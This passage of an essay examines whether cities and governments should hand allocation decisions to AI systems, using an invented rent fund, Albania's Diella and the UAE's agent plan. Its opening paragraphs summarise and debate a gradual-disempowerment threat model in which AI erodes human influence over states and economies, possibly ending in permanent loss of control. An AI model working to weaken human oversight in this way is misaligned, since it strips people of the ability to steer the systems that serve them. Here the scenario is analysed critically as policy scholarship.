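Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from one organisation to society as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so they can't neglect people entirely. If AI does more of this work, the systems will need people less, and people may also become less able to steer them because they will have less to bargain with.

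States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Governments that depend less on taxing their citizens' work tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where AI produces most of the wealth. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Companies and governments that insist on careful human oversight would lose ground to those that don't, so each handover could make sense to the people who approve it. Losing human influence in one area would make losses in others harder to resist. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend the money on influencing policy. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

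This argument applies to the rent fund in a small way. Officials can refuse to apply an absurd rule, warn a councillor or talk to a journalist, so running the fund without them removes some of the people who might have objected. But the city faces much less competitive pressure than companies or armies do, since no rival fund will drive the city's out of business for being slow. The main pressure comes from the city's own budget, and the council can resist that if it wants to.

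Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument counts only the forces that speed up the loss of control. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The withdrawn systems in Amsterdam, Austria and Australia support this view to some extent, because critics and courts helped to stop them, although Australia's Robodebt did much harm first. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that pressure in one area undermines resistance in the others. The disagreement is therefore about which forces are stronger, and evidence from a few public benefit systems can't settle it.

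Another critical essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing over decisions is bad. It argues that if AI systems reliably want what people want, they could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans, and refusing to hand over could be a grave mistake. The essay also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerge. A single organisation could do so only if it still had the necessary staff, skills and records, which it can check.

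### Why dependence may be harmless

People safely depend on many tools. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give automatic gearboxes and computer typing as examples, which have made older skills unnecessary for most people. The invented city already relies on payment software, and nobody suggests that its officials practise handing out cash. In these cases, users can quickly see whether the tool has worked, can buy a similar one from another supplier, and don't have to answer for a judgement they no longer understand. Allocation decisions meet these conditions much less well, although completeness checks come close.

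Even the accounting firm may have benefited overall from its software. It had seven years of accurate reports and saved time, followed by two difficult years. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considers automated software highly beneficial and thinks complacency left his team unprepared. On this view, the firm's mistake was to remove the software without preparing for its absence.

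Stages also do not in themselves cause dependence. A city that hands over every decision at once and dismisses its officials becomes dependent on the first day. Stages at least set dates on which somebody has to decide whether to continue. Zhou's hospital unit tried an AI tool for colonoscopy for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped, which was easy because its doctors had barely changed how they worked.

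On the other hand, a slow introduction gives skills more time to fade unnoticed. After five years of small steps, the city may have nobody who remembers how to do the work, whereas the officials who remain after an abrupt handover were doing it a month ago. Neither the accounting case nor the colonoscopy study compared gradual with abrupt introduction. The most defensible conclusion is that stages reduce dependence if the city checks at each one that it can still go back, and that without those checks they may only hide it.

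### A month without the system

The organisation can make that check by estimating how much time and money it would need to run for a month without the system. The table gives this estimate for the invented fund, which makes 1,000 decisions a month. The precautions in the last column are the unaided files, drills, reserve staff and yearly trial of the records described above. Officials cost €40 an hour and temporary staff €70.

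| Invented fund | When control begins | Five years later, no precautions | Five years later, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Hours needed | 250 | 400 | 300 |
| Hours trained officials can supply | 250 | 100 | 250 |
| Hours from temporary staff | 0 | 300 | 50 |
| Wages | €10,000 | €25,000 | €13,500 |
| Supplier's help and data recovery | €0 | €15,000 | €1,500 |
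| Total cost | €10,000 | €40,000 | €15,000 |
| Working days before the first manual decision | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The city should decide in advance what it could bear, for example €20,000 from its reserves and a delay of three working days. Precautions would keep the fund within these limits, but without precautions it would exceed both after five years and so be dependent, even if its officials felt confident they could cope.

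The rising cost also makes the city slower to act on a suspected fault. In the earlier example, a month without the system cost €10,000 and a fault could waste €40,000, so the city should demote the system once the chance of a fault exceeded 20%. If a month without the system costs €40,000, that threshold rises to 50%, or to about 27% with precautions. On cost alone, a careful official could then be right to leave a system running that she would once have stopped.

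The precautions cost roughly €15,000 a year and save €25,000 each time the city has to manage without the system for a month. The savings cover the cost only if this happens about once every 20 months, which would be often for a system that has passed its gates. The better argument for the precautions is that they avoid a delay of 13 working days, which would leave about 620 decisions waiting. Some of the households affected will have an eviction date within the fortnight.

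An estimate on paper will probably be too optimistic, because the people who make it don't know what they have forgotten. The city could test itself by running without the system for a week each year and for a month every few years. A week alone would make the result look too good, since staff can work late and postpone other duties for a few days. The month should include a lottery draw and the fund's regular financial report. At the accounting firm, the missing entries were noticed only some months after the software had gone, so the city also needs a blind review of the files its officials decided during the test.

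If the fund fails, the council can pay to rebuild its capacity or accept that it depends on the system. Accepting dependence may be reasonable for completeness checks, provided the city arranges a second supplier and plans for breakdowns, as it would for its payment software. Accepting it for refusals would be much harder to defend, because the ability to take the work back is one of the main protections a staged introduction offers applicants.

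## Whether a good record gives the right to decide

Even if the invented city could take the work back at any time, it would need a right to hand it over in the first place. A law or a vote could supply that right. A supporter of gradual introduction might hope that the system's track record could supply it too. The argument has three premises:

1. The system allocates better than officials do, by an agreed standard.
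2. People therefore do better by following its decisions than by deciding for themselves.
3. An authority that meets this condition is legitimate.

If all three are true, a good enough record gives the system the right to decide. The third premise comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who called it the normal justification thesis in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz held that people have reasons to act whether or not anyone gives them orders. He argued that the normal way to show that someone has authority over them is to show that they would follow those reasons better by treating that person's instructions as binding than by using their own judgement. One of his main examples is an arbitrator, whose ruling replaces the two parties' own views of their dispute.

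The thesis suits a staged introduction because it makes authority depend on evidence and lets it cover only some matters. In an earlier invented example, the system was wrong about 0.4% of ordinary tenancies and 12% of sublet rooms. If an experienced official is wrong about 2% of both, she has reason to follow the system on ordinary tenancies and her own judgment on sublet rooms. Operating limits would then mark where the system has authority as well as where it is safe to use. But unlike the parties to an arbitration, who have usually agreed to it, rent applicants have not agreed to let the system decide.

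### Agreeing on the standard

The first premise assumes that people agree on what counts as allocating well. Suppose 200 of the invented fund's 800 borderline households are in the deepest poverty, and the system would fund 60 of them while the lottery would fund about 100. The system would still prevent about 20 more evictions than the lottery, as in the earlier example, but it would help about 40 fewer of the poorest households. Ten more years of records would make both figures more precise, but people could still disagree about which matters more.

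The city council could settle this by voting for one of the goals, which would give residents who lose the vote some reason to accept the result. But part of the system's claim to authority would then come from the vote rather than from its record. The vote would also leave gaps. Councillors who choose to prevent evictions may not say whether evicting a family of five counts for more than evicting a single person, in which case the developer will decide by choosing the measure. The UK's liver scheme also had agreed aims, but a five-year limit in its formula affected who came first.

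### Who does better by following the system

The second premise is easiest to defend when applied to officials. An official's job is to apply the fund's criteria, and a careful record can show that she would apply them more accurately by following the system. This gives her a reason to defer to it, but it doesn't yet show why an applicant should accept the result.

In the invented tracking year, the system's choice would have prevented more evictions than the lottery, but half of the borderline households would have lost their chance of a grant.

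Raz's defenders can reply that the reasons that apply to people include moral ones, so a household may have reason to accept a decision that hurts it if the money saves more homes elsewhere. Most people accept similar reasoning when emergency rooms treat the sickest patients first. But the household has this reason only if saving the most homes is the right standard, which is already in dispute.

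Another answer is that everyone would have agreed to the system before knowing which group they were in, because the average risk is lower. This argument works well for random errors, which could fall on anyone, and for a lottery, which exposes every household to the same risk. It works less well for a rule that sorts people by recorded facts, since some households could tell from those facts that they would lose.

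### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund rejects the third premise. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Estlund holds that someone who is right must still justify being in charge, in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and a group of experts may share biases that nobody has yet identified.

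A track record answers part of this objection. People who claim the right to rule as experts usually offer their education or reputation as proof, whereas the city can measure the system and its officials on the same files. Hardly anyone could reasonably dispute the result for completeness checks, where a payslip is either there or missing. For borderline households, people can still dispute the standard, and therefore who the expert is.

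Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, through a procedure that all reasonable people can accept. On a similar view, the city should require a good record but not treat it as enough to give the right to decide. The candidate with the highest mark in a civil service exam becomes an official only when someone with the power to appoint her does so. The council can use a gate in the same way as the exam, to judge whom it would be sensible to appoint.

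Where the law allows it, the council could then appoint the system much as it appoints officials. But the council can call an official to a meeting, ask them to justify a refusal and dismiss them. These measures do little to hold software accountable, so the council also has to name a person who will answer for the system's decisions.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) starts from the view that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. Some algorithms are so complex that almost nobody can follow their reasoning. He argues that if governments rely on them, people lose the ability to question decisions, even if the decisions are excellent. He worries more about systems that people could not follow even with full access than about secrecy. He considers resisting such systems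 and accommodating them, and doubts that either would fully solve the problem.

Existing officials may not meet this standard either. An official might approve a grant after a phone call to the landlord and never record why, or refuse a hundred households with the same pasted sentence. The applicants had no say in the criteria and may not know who decided. Software can be easier to examine, because the city can change one fact in a file and see whether the result changes. If the system is a short published rule, an adviser can work out the result by hand.

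This reply shows that the city can't defend its old process merely by pointing out that a human ran it. But it supports the system only in comparison with the officials. If neither process gives people reasons they can challenge, the system may be at least as legitimate as the officials and still lack the right to decide. The city would then have to improve whichever process it keeps.

In a commentary on government AI, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people needed. Some people lost 20% to 50% of their care before courts stopped the systems. According to the commentary, nobody could fully explain the Arkansas algorithm, not even its creators. The nurses may have been inconsistent too, but a patient could at least ask a nurse why she had cut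 the hours and tell her what she had missed.

### What a record can supply

The three kinds of legitimacy in the surveys described earlier also help sort these objections. *Governing in Europe* (Fritz Scharpf, 1999) distinguished input legitimacy (participation) from output legitimacy (results), and Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy (procedure). Here the terms describe what could justify a decision rather than what people believe, which is what the surveys measured.

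| Source of legitimacy | Question in the invented fund | What a record can supply | What else the city needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Who chose the fund's goal? | Who gains and loses under each goal | A council vote, after hearing from applicants |
| Procedure | Can a refused household find out why and challenge it? | How long appeals take and how often they succeed | Reasons for each decision and an independent appeal |
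| Results | Does the money prevent evictions? | Most of the evidence | Agreement on which results count |

Schmidt argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other. A government with little public involvement may gain some legitimacy by performing well, and an elected one may keep some while performing badly. A good process can't make up for a lack of either, but a bad one can undermine both. If she is right, a strong record might excuse the city from holding a vote on every technical setting, but it could not excuse refusing people without giving reasons.

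Individual consent can do little to give the system a right to decide, because a household facing eviction is not free to refuse. A choice between software and an official would be more genuine, but households with experienced advisers would soon learn which one tended to give more to cases like theirs. It would be fairer for the city to let everyone ask for a human review after the decision.

### What reversibility adds

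Reversibility limits harm and also adds some legitimacy. A council that can demote the system leaves the next council and the people who elect it a choice that a permanent handover would take away. An expiry date helps further by requiring someone with public authority to decide again.

However, being able to withdraw the system's authority doesn't give the city the right to grant it. A police officer who detains someone without legal grounds acts wrongly even if she can release them the next morning. Also, only the city can demote the system, so a household that is refused has to appeal.

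The council must also be able to use its power to switch the system off. If the fund has come to depend on the system, the council can still vote to do so but has little real choice. Reversibility therefore adds to legitimacy only while the city can run the fund without the system.

### What the city owes to people harmed by the trial

Suppose the invented city gains the legal authority to automate refusals. As in an earlier example, officials would wrongly refuse 76 households a year and the system only 30. If the two groups don't overlap, 76 households gain from the change and 30 lose. Having 46 fewer wrongful refusals is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't justify the refusal to any of the 30 households that an official would have funded.

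Those households bear the harm while the city gains knowledge and saves money. The city should therefore tell applicants about the trial before it begins. Utah's medical board was not told about the prescription pilot in advance. The city should also compensate people for wrongful refusals without making them prove negligence.

Wrong awards need a different remedy, because nobody can identify the households that would otherwise have won those grants in the lottery. The city was willing to accept eight wrong awards a year, so it could add eight grants to the lottery from the start. This would cost up to €24,000 a year, a third of the €72,000 that the system saves in the earlier example.

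One objection is that the fund never compensated people for officials' mistakes, so paying only for software errors would be arbitrary and would make the system look more expensive than it is. The city could answer this objection by compensating people for both kinds of error. It still owes something extra to households in the early months of the trial, because it exposed them to a less tested procedure partly to learn from the results. At least, it should use what it learned from their cases and publish it.

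### Albania's AI minister

Albania announced an AI system's authority over tenders before the system had any record of judging them. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister who would assess each bid for a public contract and make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella had launched that January as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. Even an excellent record at that job would be almost no evidence that it could compare two offers to build a road.

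The argument for Diella rested largely on the real failings of existing officials. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) reports that 30 former senior officials had been prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases. If people take bribes to choose who wins contracts, a system without private interests looks attractive even before it has a record.

But someone has to build and run the system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. These are accusations, and ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) found no indication that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. They still show the weakness in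 the argument, because taking decisions away from corruptible officials gives more power to the people who write the specifications, choose the data and control updates, and those people can be corrupt too.

Brojka points out that a model trained on past tenders may learn to favour the companies that won through hidden bribery. A high rate of agreement with past awards would then count against the system. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several points in the process, but the amendments don't specify which institution is liable when something goes wrong.

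The government has since described a more modest role. In Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, Rama says that a very high percentage of the process will involve no humans, but that committees will always keep the final decision. That would place the system in the advisory stage, at least formally. He has also promised that businesses with concerns can check the process by hand. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him acknowledging that this differs from the original presentation. It also reports that he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella.

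Most of this still has to be built. Rama said at a press conference that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had not objected to them, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. In July 2026 he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) reports. Brojka understood that the tender system would be separate from the existing chatbot, although ministers call both Diella. If so, the tender system will start with no track record of its own.

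Because of the delay, the new system has apparently not yet decided any tenders, so Albania could still begin with a proper tracking stage in 2027. That would give it some evidence before 2028, though not on whether the chosen companies finish their contracts well.

### What Albania's Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It did not rule on the merits because it held that the decrees set no general rules for it to review and that the members had no standing to raise a dispute over powers.

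The court's reasoning nevertheless implies that a perfect record would make Diella a better tool but give it no authority. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Such powers come from the constitution and the law, and responsibility stays with the official or body that holds them. The court also found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and was never appointed to the Council of Ministers.

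According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court also set conditions for using AI in government, including a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Reversibility is thus one requirement among several and does not replace the legal basis.

The court made these statements while declining to decide the case, so it is uncertain how far they will bind the government. One judge agreed with the result but objected that the majority had gone beyond the request. Two others dissented and would have decided the merits, because in their view a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

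If, under the ruling, responsibility stays with whoever holds the legal power, a company that loses a tender needs to know who that is. But ABC Color reported in September 2026 that the government had never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The promise that committees will decide helps only if their members have the time and skill to reject a recommendation drawn from more than 40 public registries.

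### The United Arab Emirates' plan for half of government

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger change, a plan to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said AI was "no longer a tool", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). Albania's court later took the view that Diella was still a tool.

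The government set the 50% target before most of the systems had a record, but ministries are to introduce the agents in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before wider use. However, the same announcement makes the speed of adoption one of the measures by which the government will judge its ministers. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* adds that a team in each ministry, headed by the minister, will set targets and choose the indicators for evaluating the change. The minister overseeing this evaluation could therefore damage her own rating by holding back a weak system. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who call the plan reckless, describe speed of adoption as a measure suited to a vendor.

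Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, has since set out some limits in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He says the government reviewed all its services and ruled out about 30% because a mistake would be too harmful. Ministries would have to convert about five in every seven of the remaining services to reach half of the total. Every federal agent must connect to a central "control tower" that logs its actions for continuous auditing. If an agent harms someone, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

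Al Olama also calls any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". Taken literally, this would keep agents away from decisions like those of the invented rent fund and answer much of the criticism from Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who imagine a mother losing her childcare benefits. But the government's first agents cover areas including procurement and tax auditing, where a lost contract or a mistaken audit can ruin a small business. Whether the red line protects livelihoods therefore depends on what these agents may decide and who applies it.

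Most of the services already running are simpler. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes an AI agent renewing a trade licence in Ajman and a feature in Abu Dhabi that automatically renews some licences and medical appointments. Renewing one company's licence takes nothing from another company, so even a flawless record there would be weak evidence about allocation. Medical appointments are closer to allocation, since an automatic booking may take a slot that a sicker patient needs.

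In November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy for the project. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives its targets, which include halving the time that government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. The second target is hard to interpret, because if accuracy is already 95%, it can't rise by 90%. If the target means 90% fewer errors, a 5% error rate would have to fall to 0.5%, and someone would first have to measure the current rate. The strategy refers to models "supported by" AI agents, which sounds more cautious than the April announcement, although the difference may be only in the English wording.

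The official case for the plan rests mainly on its promised results, faster and better services. Residents do not elect the country's government, and most are foreign nationals without a vote, so it can gain little legitimacy from participation. On Schmidt's account, good results could make up for some of this, but a bad process would undermine them. The control tower improves the process only if its logs benefit people outside the government. Without holding elections, the Emirates could publish the audit results, give every affected person the reasons for a decision, and let an independent body hear appeals.
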